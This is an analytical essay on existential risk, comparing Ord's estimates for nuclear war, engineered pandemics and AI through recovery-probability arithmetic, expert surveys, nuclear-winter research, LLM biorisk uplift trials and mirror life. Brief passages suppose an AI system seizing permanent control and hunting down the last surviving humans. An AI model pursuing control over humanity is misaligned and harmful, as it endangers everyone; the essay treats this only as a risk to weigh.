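A society that rebuilds could collapse again. Rodriguez thought there might be enough natural resources to recover once or even a few times, but was much less confident about many recoveries. The existing tools for modelling several cycles are mostly calculators that rely on probabilities the reader enters, so they help organise opinions but don't provide the missing evidence.

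A simple version shows when repetition matters. Suppose that survivors of any collapse have a probability r of rebuilding, and that each industrial civilisation has a probability s of becoming permanently safe before it collapses. Let V be the chance that survivors of a collapse, or their descendants, eventually reach safety. They must first rebuild, and then either become safe or collapse and start again:

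V = r × [s + (1 − s) × V]

The expression in square brackets is the chance that an industrial civilisation reaches safety, so a collapse multiplies humanity's prospects by r. If r is 95%, a collapse reduces those prospects by 5%. The possibility of further collapses does not by itself make the loss larger, because the civilisation that fell faced that possibility too.

The loss grows if each recovery makes the next one harder. Suppose the first recovery has a 95% chance of success but uses up the remaining coal, which lowers the chance to 90% for every later recovery. The first collapse then removes about 7% of humanity's prospects if s is 50%, and about 9% if s is 10%. On the figures attributed to MacAskill, running out of coal less than doubles the damage.

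Now suppose that humanity still has a 95% chance of recovering from a first collapse but cannot recover from a second. The first collapse then reduces humanity's prospects by about 36% if s is 50% and about 49% if s is 10%, because any later collapse would be permanent. In expected terms, that is as bad as a 36% or 49% chance of losing everything at once. The values of s are invented, but the calculation shows that a high chance of rebuilding once does not guarantee a low non-recovery probability.

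### What kind of civilisation would return

Survivors might rebuild industry without regaining current values. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that some people believe these values are fragile and that a second industrial civilisation would have different ones, though he did not rely on this argument himself. The new values could be better or worse, and worse ones would be an existential catastrophe only if later generations could not correct them.

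Surviving institutions and values also account for the largest speed-up in Rodriguez's calculation. If they last, recovery could be fast and the new civilisation might resemble the old one. Losing them would slow recovery, and a recovery that takes ten thousand years would give the survivors' values much more time to change. She expected many of them to last, since religious norms and Roman political institutions have outlived the societies that produced them.

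## Nuclear war and the probability it would need

On Ord's figures, for nuclear war to match AI as an existential risk, the probability that humanity never recovers from it would have to be 10% ÷ 5%, or 200%, which is impossible. Even if humanity were certain never to recover, the existential risk from nuclear war would be only 5%, so the AI estimate would also have to halve for the two to be equal.

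Ord put the risk from engineered pandemics at only 3.3%, so nuclear war could overtake it more easily. That would happen once c rose above about 67%, 33 times the 2% he chose.

If c were 90%, the bleakest view of recovery that Ord described to Wiblin and colleagues, the nuclear risk would be 4.5%, above pandemics and below AI. But that 90% applies only once civilisation has collapsed. For c to reach 67%, about three in four full-scale wars would have to make civilisation collapse everywhere, and Ord found it very hard to see how a nuclear war could do that.

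Lowering the estimate of AI risk wouldn't be enough to make nuclear war the largest risk either. If the AI risk were 2%, the lower figure Ord was willing to consider, the break-even value of c against AI would fall to 40%. But engineered pandemics would then be the largest of the three risks, so nuclear war would still need a c of 67% to rank first.

Raising only the hazard also has a limit. If c stays at 2%, a war that was certain to happen would carry an existential risk of 2%, less than Ord's estimate for either AI or engineered pandemics. Anyone who accepts those two estimates therefore has to raise c to rank nuclear war higher, however likely they think war is.

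### How likely a nuclear war is

Many published estimates of the chance of nuclear war are well above 5%, partly because they include smaller wars. 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons* puts the chance of a nuclear war of any size in the next hundred years at 20% to 50%. The break-even c against AI is then 50% if the chance of war is 20%, and 20% if the chance is 50%.

80,000 Hours' best guess is that there is about a 10% chance of a war killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If the chance over a full century is also 10%, the break-even value is 100%, meaning every such war would have to cause an existential catastrophe for the risk to match AI's. Extending the same annual rate to a full hundred years raises the chance of such a war to about 13% and lowers the break-even value to 78%.

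The largest survey of specialists comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts, 1% among superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the US public.

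The experts' 5% equals Ord's figure, but it covers about a fifth of the time and a much smaller disaster. Spread over the 21 calendar years from 2024 to 2044, it is about 0.24% a year. At that constant rate, the probability over a century is 22%, and the break-even c against AI is 46%.

Williams and colleagues also collected earlier surveys. In 1997, the median estimate among 11 nuclear experts was a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years. In 2015, the Project for Study of the 21st Century asked 50 national security experts about a nuclear conflict that kills more people than the Second World War, which is closer to what Ord had in mind. Their median estimate was 5% over 25 years.

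The table extends these forecasts to a century where necessary and compares them with Ord's 10% for AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics.

| Who estimated it | What counts as the disaster | Chance in 100 years | Break-even c against AI | Break-even c against pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Full-scale war | 5% | 200% | 67% |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 4.7% | 214% | 71% |
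| 80,000 Hours | Over a tenth of humanity killed | about 10% | 100% | 33% |
| Security experts, 2015 | More deaths than the Second World War | 19% | 54% | 18% |
| Nuclear experts, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 22% | 46% | 15% |
| US public, 2024 | At least 10 million deaths | 39% | 25% | 8% |
| 80,000 Hours | Any nuclear war | 20–50% | 50–20% | 17–7% |
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Any use in combat | 50% | 20% | 7% |

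The 2015 row is uncertain because Williams and colleagues report the result as 5% over 25 years in their text but as 6.8% by 2030 in their table, where they convert it to 0.45% a year. That rate would make the hazard 36% a century and the break-even value about 28%.

All the extended figures assume that the danger stays constant, which participants in the 2024 survey did not expect. The median participant thought a violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The median expert thought six proposed policies, including a secure crisis communications network for leaders, would together halve it. Halving the experts' 5% estimate lowers the hazard for the century to about 11% and raises the break-even value to 88%.

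Extending short-term forecasts to a century is especially risky. In 2005, the Lugar Survey of 79 experts on security and the spread of nuclear weapons gave a median estimate of 20% for a nuclear attack within ten years, which compounds to 89% over a century. No attack occurred in that decade. That doesn't refute a 20% forecast, but the 80,000 Hours profile also suggests that estimates above 1% a year are probably too high for an average year.

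The lower break-even values in the table are harder to reach than they look because they require smaller wars to be existential catastrophes too. Ten million deaths is a little over 0.1% of the world's population. According to an estimate in the 80,000 Hours profile, a single 800-kiloton warhead over New York could kill up to about 2 million people, so a war that destroyed five or six large cities might meet the ten-million threshold. The experts in the 2024 survey also divided the risk fairly evenly among several possible conflicts, including one between India and Pakistan and one on the Korean Peninsula.

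Suppose Ord's 5% is the full-scale part of the experts' 22%. If every full-scale war caused an existential catastrophe, those wars would supply 5 of the 10 percentage points needed to match AI. Smaller wars make up the other 17 points of the experts' estimate, and about 30% of them would also have to cause an existential catastrophe to supply the remaining 5. Very few people who think humanity could survive a war between the superpowers would believe that a war that killed one person in 800 had a 30% chance of causing one.

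80,000 Hours puts the existential risk from nuclear war at around 0.01% over the next hundred years. Dividing that by its hazard for a war of any size gives a current c of between 0.02% and 0.05%. To match Ord's figure for AI, c would have to rise a thousandfold. A 2008 survey of global catastrophic risks that 80,000 Hours cites gave more pessimistic answers. Converted to the period from 2024 to 2100, they are about 26% for a nuclear war that kills at least a million people and 0.8% for human extinction from nuclear war. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a c of about 3%, close to Ord's 2%.

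### Whether the war itself could be final

No arsenal that has ever existed could kill everyone through explosions alone. 80,000 Hours estimates that destroying every urban area on Earth would take about 175,000 warheads of 800 kilotons each, or 140,000 megatons in total. The world's arsenals peaked at about 15,800 megatons, and only 55% of people live in urban areas. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that even the Cold War arsenals at their height could not have produced enough fallout to threaten extinction, though fallout was once the main fear.

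Nuclear winter is the more serious possibility. Rain and gravity soon remove soot from the lower atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere can block sunlight for years. The severity of the cooling therefore depends on how much of a city burns, how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises.

Researchers disagree about how much a nuclear war would cool the climate. Alan Robock, Brian Toon and their co-authors modelled an exchange between India and Pakistan with 100 warheads of 15 kilotons each, and found that temperatures would fall by about 1 to 2°C for three to ten years. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the same exchange and found a drop of 0 to 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. Each group has criticised the other's model, and 80,000 Hours finds criticisms on both sides plausible.

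Counting papers does not settle the dispute, because six of the nine studies on a list that 80,000 Hours consulted have Robock or Toon as an author, so they are not independent. A study by Pausata and colleagues also broadly agrees with them, but Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons funded it. The US Departments of Energy and Defense funded the Los Alamos work, and they may prefer a low estimate because opponents of nuclear weapons use nuclear winter to argue for disarmament, although a frightening estimate could strengthen deterrence. 80,000 Hours guesses that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates.

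The death toll would depend heavily on how much the planet cooled. 80,000 Hours concludes from studies of smoke and famine that cooling of more than 1°C could plausibly kill around a billion people, and that cooling of about 4°C could kill around eight billion. The second figure is close to the world's population, which is hard to reconcile with the organisation's view that people in much of the southern hemisphere would survive. 80,000 Hours calls these studies highly uncertain. Robock and Toon also wrote many of them.

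But the dispute matters less for the non-recovery probability, c, than one might expect. If the Los Alamos group is right, c is probably lower than it would otherwise be. If Robock and Toon are right, c may still be very low, judging by an estimate from Luke Oman, who co-authored Robock's 2007 paper. That paper included a scenario with 150 million tonnes of soot, and Oman put the chance that this much soot would reduce the human population to zero at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Two colleagues he consulted also thought the chance was very low but gave no numbers.

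Multiplying Oman's range by Ord's 5% gives an extinction risk of between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 200,000 over a century. Ord's 2% for c is 200 to 2,000 times as high as Oman's figure. Both could be right, because Oman estimated only the chance of extinction from one amount of soot, while Ord also allowed for unrecoverable collapse, larger future arsenals and unmodelled effects. But the risk from nuclear winter as currently understood accounts for almost none of the 2%, and an even smaller share of the 67% needed to pass pandemics.

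Scouras (2019) goes further in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, stating that nuclear war "is not an existential risk as is sometimes carelessly claimed". But he also describes both its likelihood and its consequences as highly uncertain, and if the consequences are that uncertain, it is difficult to rule out the worst of them so firmly.

The US Congress ordered a new review of the science, published as the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, all detonated in the northern hemisphere. It assumed that each country would use about half its stockpile and keep the rest to defend itself against others. Many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, far more than countries now have.

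These assumptions are milder than those of the 1980s, but the committee did not conclude that the effects would be mild. It did no modelling of its own and did not predict the effects of any of the four scenarios. It found that uncertainty accumulates at every step, from the choice of targets to the fires, the climate, the harvests and people's responses. Modern building materials may burn differently from those in the cities that burned in the Second World War, and nobody knows how much soot the rain would remove. The National Academies recommend that several teams run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

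Some of the effects the committee considered would directly affect recovery, though radioactive fallout was outside its remit. The oceans could stay cold for decades after the soot has gone. Spreading ice and snow would reflect more sunlight, which could cause long-lasting ice age conditions. In the worst cases, the light available to marine plants could fall by half. Ord's scenario in which New Zealand survives largely intact relies partly on the country's fishing fleet, so a prolonged loss of marine life would make it less plausible. Research suggests New Zealand's farms could feed the population through a nuclear winter, but the country imports all its refined fuel, and harvests and deliveries would suffer without diesel.

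These possibilities are good reasons not to use Oman's figure as the whole of c, but they do not bring c close to the break-even value. With Ord's hazard, nuclear war would pass pandemics only if two in three full-scale wars caused damage from which no surviving population ever recovered. The committee did not assign a probability to an ice age.

### Larger arsenals after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each until it expired in February 2026. Deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bomber bases. Before the treaty expired, the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the two countries could roughly double their deployed warheads within a few months by loading existing warheads onto existing missiles.

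That would raise their combined limit from 3,100 warheads to about 6,200. If each country used half, the war would involve about 3,100 warheads, about 50% more than in the National Academies' largest scenario. More burning cities would mean more soot, so the end of the treaty is a reason to raise c. But the extra warheads would come from existing reserves, and the world total would still be about 12,000, down from about 70,000 in 1986.

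A long arms race would matter more. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States and Russia could respond to China's build-up by enlarging their arsenals, and total stockpiles could exceed 100,000 weapons by 2050 if China expanded as fast as the Soviet Union once did, though it considers this unlikely. Forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave about a 10% chance of more than 500,000 nuclear weapons by 2075, although only 19 people had answered.

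International tension makes countries build more weapons and also makes war more likely, so a war this century may well follow a build-up. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all full-scale wars followed an enormous build-up and that all of those wars were existential catastrophes. Then c would be at least 50%, and on Ord's 5% hazard the existential risk would be at least 2.5%, which could still be below the pandemic estimate. If the arms race also raised the hazard to 7%, the risk would be at least 3.5%, slightly more than the pandemic estimate and about a third of the AI estimate. Both assumptions are extreme, but a future arms race is a more credible route to a high c than a war fought with today's weapons.

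### Damage through later disasters

A nuclear war could also ruin the future by leaving the survivors more vulnerable to other threats. Carl Shulman, who researches existential risk, thinks Ord's estimate of the extinction risk from nuclear war is too high, but that most of the existential danger from nuclear weapons is indirect. His argument does not depend on a severe nuclear winter, so evidence like Oman's does not refute it.

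In one of Shulman's examples, a state with a large secret biological weapons programme might release its whole arsenal at once during an all-out war, just when the war had wrecked other countries' defences against disease. In another, a war destroys the economies of NATO and Russia and the supply of advanced computer chips, leaving China's government dominant while someone is developing very powerful AI. Shulman thinks this would make a big difference to the chance of permanent totalitarianism, in which one dictator's values override everyone else's. He also expects a war to damage international cooperation and the parts of liberal democracy that depended on historical luck.

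80,000 Hours considered similar indirect effects and guessed that they are no more likely to cause an existential catastrophe than the direct effects are. Survivors might be more vulnerable to a pandemic, or warlords might get hold of powerful weapons. But survivors might also be more careful, and slower technological progress might give them more time to deal with new threats. 80,000 Hours prefers a world with more liberal democratic influence, but considers it very hard to predict in which direction a war would change values. Its profile also rates the chance that any values become fixed for the very long term as very low, even with advanced AI. If indirect effects are no larger than direct ones, they would at most double the total, raising Ord's nuclear figure from 0.1% to 0.2%.

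The uncertainty about direction weakens Shulman's second example more than his first, since it is hard to see how releasing an arsenal of biological weapons could make the future safer. The claim about fixed values also fits poorly with Ord's 10% estimate for AI, which is based on the assumption that AI could permanently take control of the future from humanity. Anyone who accepts that assumption should worry about who is in charge when powerful AI arrives. Shulman is therefore probably right that the indirect danger from a full-scale war is larger than the risk of extinction from cold and hunger.

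It would still have to be extraordinarily large to change the ranking. Let b be the existential risk humanity faces from everything else if there is no war, and b₁ the same risk after a war. The indirect contribution to the century's existential risk is

h × (b₁ − b)

Ord puts the total existential risk at about 1 in 6, almost none of it directly from nuclear war, so b, the risk from everything else, is about 17%. If a full-scale war doubled b to 33%, its indirect contribution would be the 5% chance of war times the 17-point increase, or about 0.8%. That is eight times his estimate for nuclear war and a quarter of his estimate for pandemics. To match pandemics through indirect effects alone, nuclear war would have to raise b to about 83%.

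The AI route in Shulman's argument, in which nuclear war makes a later AI catastrophe more likely, also cannot raise the risk from nuclear war to the level of AI. Suppose a full-scale war would raise the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 100%. If the chance of such a war is 5%, the added risk is 4.5 percentage points (5% of 90), which is still less than the 10% from AI. Even this figure assumes that the later catastrophe is counted under nuclear war rather than AI.

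If the probability of nuclear war is as high as the experts' 22%, and a war would double all other risks, nuclear war would contribute about 3.6%, slightly more than Ord's figure for pandemics. But this assumes that smaller wars would do as much harm as larger ones. Shulman's example requires a war that destroys NATO, Russia and the world's chip supply, and most of the wars in that 22% would probably leave them standing.

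Ord's estimate of the danger from wars between great powers includes indirect effects. According to the introduction to his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he thinks these wars effectively pose more than one percentage point of existential risk over the next century, which is more than ten times his figure for nuclear war. Some of that risk presumably comes from wars that stay conventional, but if exactly one point came from full-scale nuclear war, c would in effect be 20%. That is much higher than 2% but less than a third of the value needed to match pandemics.

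Shulman has argued that concern for future generations favours work on AI and, to a lesser extent, on biological threats. He does not claim that this order should change.

### Two estimates that seem to reverse the order

80,000 Hours also lists two estimates from 2018 that are far higher than Ord's. It attributes a 0.3% annual chance of existential catastrophe to David Denkenberger, who researches ways to feed people after a global disaster, and converts this to about 20% by 2100. Taken at face value, this is about twice Ord's estimate of the risk from AI, which covers a longer period.

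But the 0.3% measured the expected loss of humanity's long-term potential, not the chance of an existential catastrophe. It came from a poll of researchers who study global catastrophic risks, and Denkenberger has said his own estimate is lower.

Nuclear war could carry a large expected loss even if humanity kept most of its potential after every war. Suppose a war has a 1% chance of happening each year and would make the long-term future 30% worse on average, perhaps because slightly worse values became permanent. The expected loss would be 0.3% of the future's value each year. Ord's 10% for AI includes only the destruction of humanity's potential. A fair comparison would also have to include the futures that AI makes somewhat worse, which would raise the AI figure.

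The 0.3% also fails the ceiling test if it is read as a probability of existential catastrophe. The experts in the 2024 survey put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at only about 0.24% a year, and on that estimate c would have to be more than 100%.

The other estimate, 0.1% a year, comes from Anders Sandberg, and it also measures lost potential. The table converts it to 3.85% by 2100, which looks like an arithmetical mistake. Over the 77 years from 2024 to 2100, the correct value is

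1 − (1 − 0.001)⁷⁷ ≈ 7.4%

The listed figure is exactly 77 × 0.05%, so whoever made the table may have used half of Sandberg's rate. Over a century, 0.1% a year comes to 9.5%, close to Ord's 10% for AI, but it is still an estimate of lost potential. 80,000 Hours seems to have given neither estimate much weight, since its summary puts the published range for existential risk from nuclear war at 0.005% to 1%.

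## Engineered pandemics and the threefold gap

The risk of nuclear war would have to be a hundred times higher to match the risk from AI. The risk of engineered pandemics, at 1 in 30 or about 3.3%, would have to be only three times higher, which is within the margin of error Ord allowed on each estimate. The two risks would be equal at 3.3% if his AI estimate were three times too high, or at 10% if his pandemic estimate were three times too low. If the AI estimate were twice too high and the pandemic estimate twice too low, pandemics would be the greater risk, at 6.7% compared with 5% for AI.

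Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that an AI risk of 2% was not very different from his own estimate of 10%. At 2%, AI would rank below engineered pandemics, and the pandemic estimate could fall by 40% before AI ranked higher again.

He also expected these estimates to change. He described his estimate for AI as an average over a broad range of possible values, and said that large, uncertain estimates could change the most with a little more evidence. His estimate for engineered pandemics is also large and uncertain. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both the experts and the superforecasters in a 2022 tournament thought biological threats less likely to cause extinction than either AI or nuclear war.

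### How far the non-recovery probability could rise

The threefold gap is small, but greater pessimism about recovery might still not close it. Ord gave no hazard probability for engineered pandemics, so the table uses four assumed values. For each, the current c is 3.3% divided by the hazard probability, and the break-even c is 10% divided by the hazard probability.

| Chance of the disaster in 100 years (h) | Current c implied by 1 in 30 | Break-even c against AI | Chance of recovery, now and at break-even |
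|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 200% | 33%, no possible value |
| 10% | 33% | 100% | 67%, 0% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% | 83%, 50% |
| 50% | 7% | 20% | 93%, 80% |

If the hazard is below 10%, raising c alone can't make pandemics match AI. The hazard must rise or the AI estimate must fall. For example, if the hazard is 5%, doubling it and raising c from 67% to 100% would close the threefold gap.

With a hazard of 50%, a fairly modest loss of confidence in recovery is enough to close the gap. Someone who now thinks humanity would recover from 93% of these disasters would only have to lower that to 80%. So a small change of view about recovery could overturn the ranking for people who accept 1 in 30 and think engineered pandemics are likely but usually survivable. People who reach the same 1 in 30 because they expect a disaster to be rare but probably unrecoverable have almost no room to become more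 pessimistic about recovery.

### Why Ord's figure is so high

Ord's reasons for the estimate suggest that he had in mind a disease designed to do harm. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries, so he thought the total natural risk, including pandemics, couldn't be much above 1 in 10,000 per century. No comparable track record limits the risk from designed diseases.

Ord gave little weight to escaped research strains, because they would be only somewhat worse than natural ones. States have far more resources than cults or terrorist groups and have built biological weapons before. The Soviet Union continued its programme for years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Ord said in 2020 that the convention's budget was about that of an average McDonald's restaurant. But Koehler pointed out that a state would presumably try hard not to infect its own people.

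Groups that want everyone dead have no such restraint. If thousands or millions of times more people have the necessary skills, it is more likely that at least one of them will have this very rare motive. Ord guessed that such people account for more of the century's risk than states do.

This guess makes the gap harder to close. An attempt to kill everyone is probably rarer than other engineered pandemics and more likely to end humanity's prospects, so h is low and c is high. Suppose, for illustration, that such attempts have a 4% chance of happening this century and that half of them would be final. They would then account for 2 of Ord's 3.3 percentage points. If all other engineered pandemics have a 16% chance, about 8% of them would have to be final to account for the remaining 1.3 points.

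Ignoring the small chance of both occurring, the combined hazard is 20% and c is 17%, as in the third row of the table. The break-even c of 50% is harder to reach than that row suggests, because deliberate attempts can supply at most 4 of the 10 points needed, even if every one of them is final. The other pandemics would have to supply the remaining 6, which would require about 38% of them to be final, four and a half times the starting share.

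### What a pandemic would leave behind

A pandemic kills people without burning cities or cooling the climate. Survivors would still have farmland, tools, power stations and libraries, and far more of each per person than before. Many machines would stop because nobody was left to run them, but they would still be there to repair or copy. Rodriguez's threshold for likely extinction, between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, assumes a catastrophe of this kind. At least 99.999% of today's roughly eight billion people would have to die to reach it.

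The worst pandemics in history fell far short of that. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the Black Death killed 5% to 14% of the world's population, and the 1918 influenza about 5%. The diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas may have killed up to 90% of the people there, about a tenth of humanity, though their toll is hard to separate from that of war and colonial occupation. All of these diseases were natural, so their death tolls are little evidence of how lethal a designed one could be.

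On the other hand, a pandemic might reach places that a nuclear war would spare. New Zealand is protected in a war partly because it is an unlikely target, but an infected traveller could arrive there before anyone knew there was an outbreak. Several distant refuges could fail for the same reason, and Rodriguez's toy calculation left out this kind of linked failure.

Reaching nearly everyone is still very hard. Wiblin raised the problem of the last 1% of people, who live in remote places or are at sea in submarines. An AI system seeking control might have a motive to look for them, whereas a disease would not, which is one reason to expect an AI takeover to be more thorough than a pandemic.

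The average c for engineered pandemics therefore probably combines many disasters from which humanity would almost certainly recover with a few that reach almost everyone. If so, a c of 17% means roughly one in six of these disasters is in the extreme group, and a c of 50% means half are. Estimates of that share depend heavily on evidence about whether any disease could reach isolated people, and hardly at all on evidence about how survivors rebuild industry.

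### Language models and the hazard

Much of the recent evidence on engineered pandemics is about whether AI systems help people make dangerous pathogens. That affects h, at least at first.

In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) examined how large language models (LLMs) might change the risk. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the survey in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

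The median expert's answer was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists in a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants did not expect this until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do it in April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that 1.5% had become the relevant forecast before the survey came out.

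In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether AI models help beginners in a laboratory, which is different from whether the models can pass a written test. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that modelled building a virus from its known genetic sequence.

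Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM.

Nine successes are too few to settle much. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so LLMs might have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters.

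Other results from the trial favour the LLM group. More people in that group than in the other completed the step in question for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

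The trial also left out some difficulties an attacker would face, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous project. But the participants were beginners using models from 2025, and a trained person with a newer model might gain much more. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

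Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists before the trial's results were known, and 65 of them again afterwards. The median respondent expected 27% of the LLM group to succeed. Virologists' median forecast, 40%, was the furthest from the actual result. After seeing the results, respondents lowered their median forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. This survey defined such an outbreak slightly more broadly than the earlier one, because it also included outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Both figures are well below 1.5%, so this panel does not seem to have treated the models' success on the virology test as a fivefold increase in danger.

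Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to forecast the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial found success rates of 25% with LLMs and 5% without. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold difference in success rate slightly more than doubled the expected risk. Even if existential risk grew in the same proportion, Ord's 3.3% would become about 7.8%, still below his figure for AI. The respondents' median forecast for the LLM group's success rate was only 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

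### Why the fivefold rise does not apply to 1 in 30

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is in the probability of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, or about one person in 80,000. Almost all such epidemics would leave humanity's long-term prospects intact, so the fivefold increase does not apply to Ord's 1 in 30, which is an estimate of existential risk. Multiplying his figure by five would wrongly raise it to 1 in 6 and put engineered pandemics well above AI.

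The survey figures can still serve as hazards, as long as c changes with them. The table extends each annual forecast to a century and holds Ord's 3.3% fixed.

| Forecast for 2028 | Chance per year | Chance in 100 years at that rate | Current c | Break-even c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues' panel, after the trial | 0.2% | 18% | 18% | 55% |
| Median expert, 2025 | 0.3% | 26% | 13% | 39% |
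| Median expert, if AI lets half of non-experts make influenza and safeguards are in place | 0.4% | 33% | 10% | 30% |
| Median expert, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 78% | 4% | 13% |

A break-even value of 13% is harder to reach than it looks because the current value has fallen to 4%. If AI produces many more small epidemics but no more of the worst ones, h rises, c falls and the existential risk does not change.

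For the existential risk to rise fivefold, the worst pandemics would have to become five times as likely too, and there are reasons to doubt that they would. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models bioterrorism in stages. It estimates separately how many people have the intent and resources, how often they succeed, whether an attack grows into an epidemic, and how many people die. An LLM that helps a beginner succeed in the laboratory does not necessarily change the death toll of a successful attack. Several scenarios in the 2025 survey concern help with known viruses, whereas Ord worried most about people who try to design something much worse than nature has produced. Parry and colleagues' definition also includes accidents, to which Ord gave little weight.

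Part of the fivefold rise may already be inside the 1 in 30. Ord assumed that the necessary skills would spread to vastly more people over the century, and LLMs are one way for that to happen. (A pandemic that AI made possible could also go under either heading, which affects the comparison from the other side.)

One can ask how much of Ord's estimate would have to scale with the survey. Let x be the share of his 3.3% that comes from attacks which LLMs make five times as likely. The new risk is roughly

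3.3% × (1 + 4x)

and it reaches 10% when x is one half. That is less outlandish than multiplying the whole figure, because Ord attributed more of the risk to small groups than to states, and small groups are the ones who most lack skill. It would not be a large step from there to a reversal if his estimate contained no allowance for better tools.

Safeguards could prevent most of the increase, however. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The figure fell to 0.4%, a third above the 0.3% baseline, if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Even if all of Ord's estimate for pandemics grew by a third, it would reach only 4.4%.

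### Mirror life and the chance of recovery

Work on mirror life is the most important recent development for c. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and natural life mostly uses only one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would consist of the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and might escape the predators that limit ordinary bacteria. They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of all plant and animal species.

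An ordinary pandemic needs people to carry it, and it leaves survivors their crops and livestock. If the warning is right, mirror bacteria could persist in the environment and attack the food supply. People on a remote island might not be safe even if they turned away every ship, and survivors would lose the food that is their main advantage over survivors of a nuclear winter. So c could be far higher for this disaster than for other engineered pandemics.

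Defences might not help much against mirror bacteria. *Microbial Primer*, a short review, concludes that neither secure laboratories nor countermeasures can currently reduce the danger to an acceptable level. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, because containment may be impossible afterwards. They report expert estimates that mirror life could be created within the next few decades.

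Other scientists are less sure. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records a September 2025 workshop requested by the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that promotes discussion of these risks. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another that natural barriers might limit progress towards a self-replicating mirror organism. They also left open whether such organisms could survive in natural environments, how immune systems would respond and whether predators would eat them. The National Academies present these as individual views and did not seek a consensus.

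Both factors are in doubt, since c would be low if mirror bacteria could not survive outdoors, and h would be low if they proved too difficult to build. Mirror bacteria alone would have to add 6.7 percentage points to raise the existential risk from engineered pandemics to 10%, up from 3.3%. That would require a 6.7% chance of a release this century if every release were an existential catastrophe, or about 13% if half were.

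That is a high hazard for something nobody yet knows how to build and many scientists want to prevent. It isn't absurd, though, because Kalra and colleagues think some people might go ahead if they reject the warnings, believe they can control the organism or want it as a weapon. Adding the full 6.7 points also assumes that Ord's 1 in 30 included no risk of this kind. It is hard to tell whether it did, because he didn't disclose the worst possibilities he knew of.

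### Fodor's much lower estimates

James Fodor thinks Ord's two largest estimates are far too high. In *Critical Review of The Precipice*, he divides each risk into stages and multiplies their probabilities. He says not to take the numbers very seriously, but they show where he disagrees with Ord.

| What has to happen for a pandemic to cause extinction | Fodor's probability |
|---|---|
| A pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible | 1% |
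| The technology to make it arrives within a century | 10% |
| Someone produces and releases it | 20% |
| Public health measures fail in all major countries | 10% |
| Treatments and vaccines fail to arrive in time | 10% |
| All five | 1 in 500,000 |

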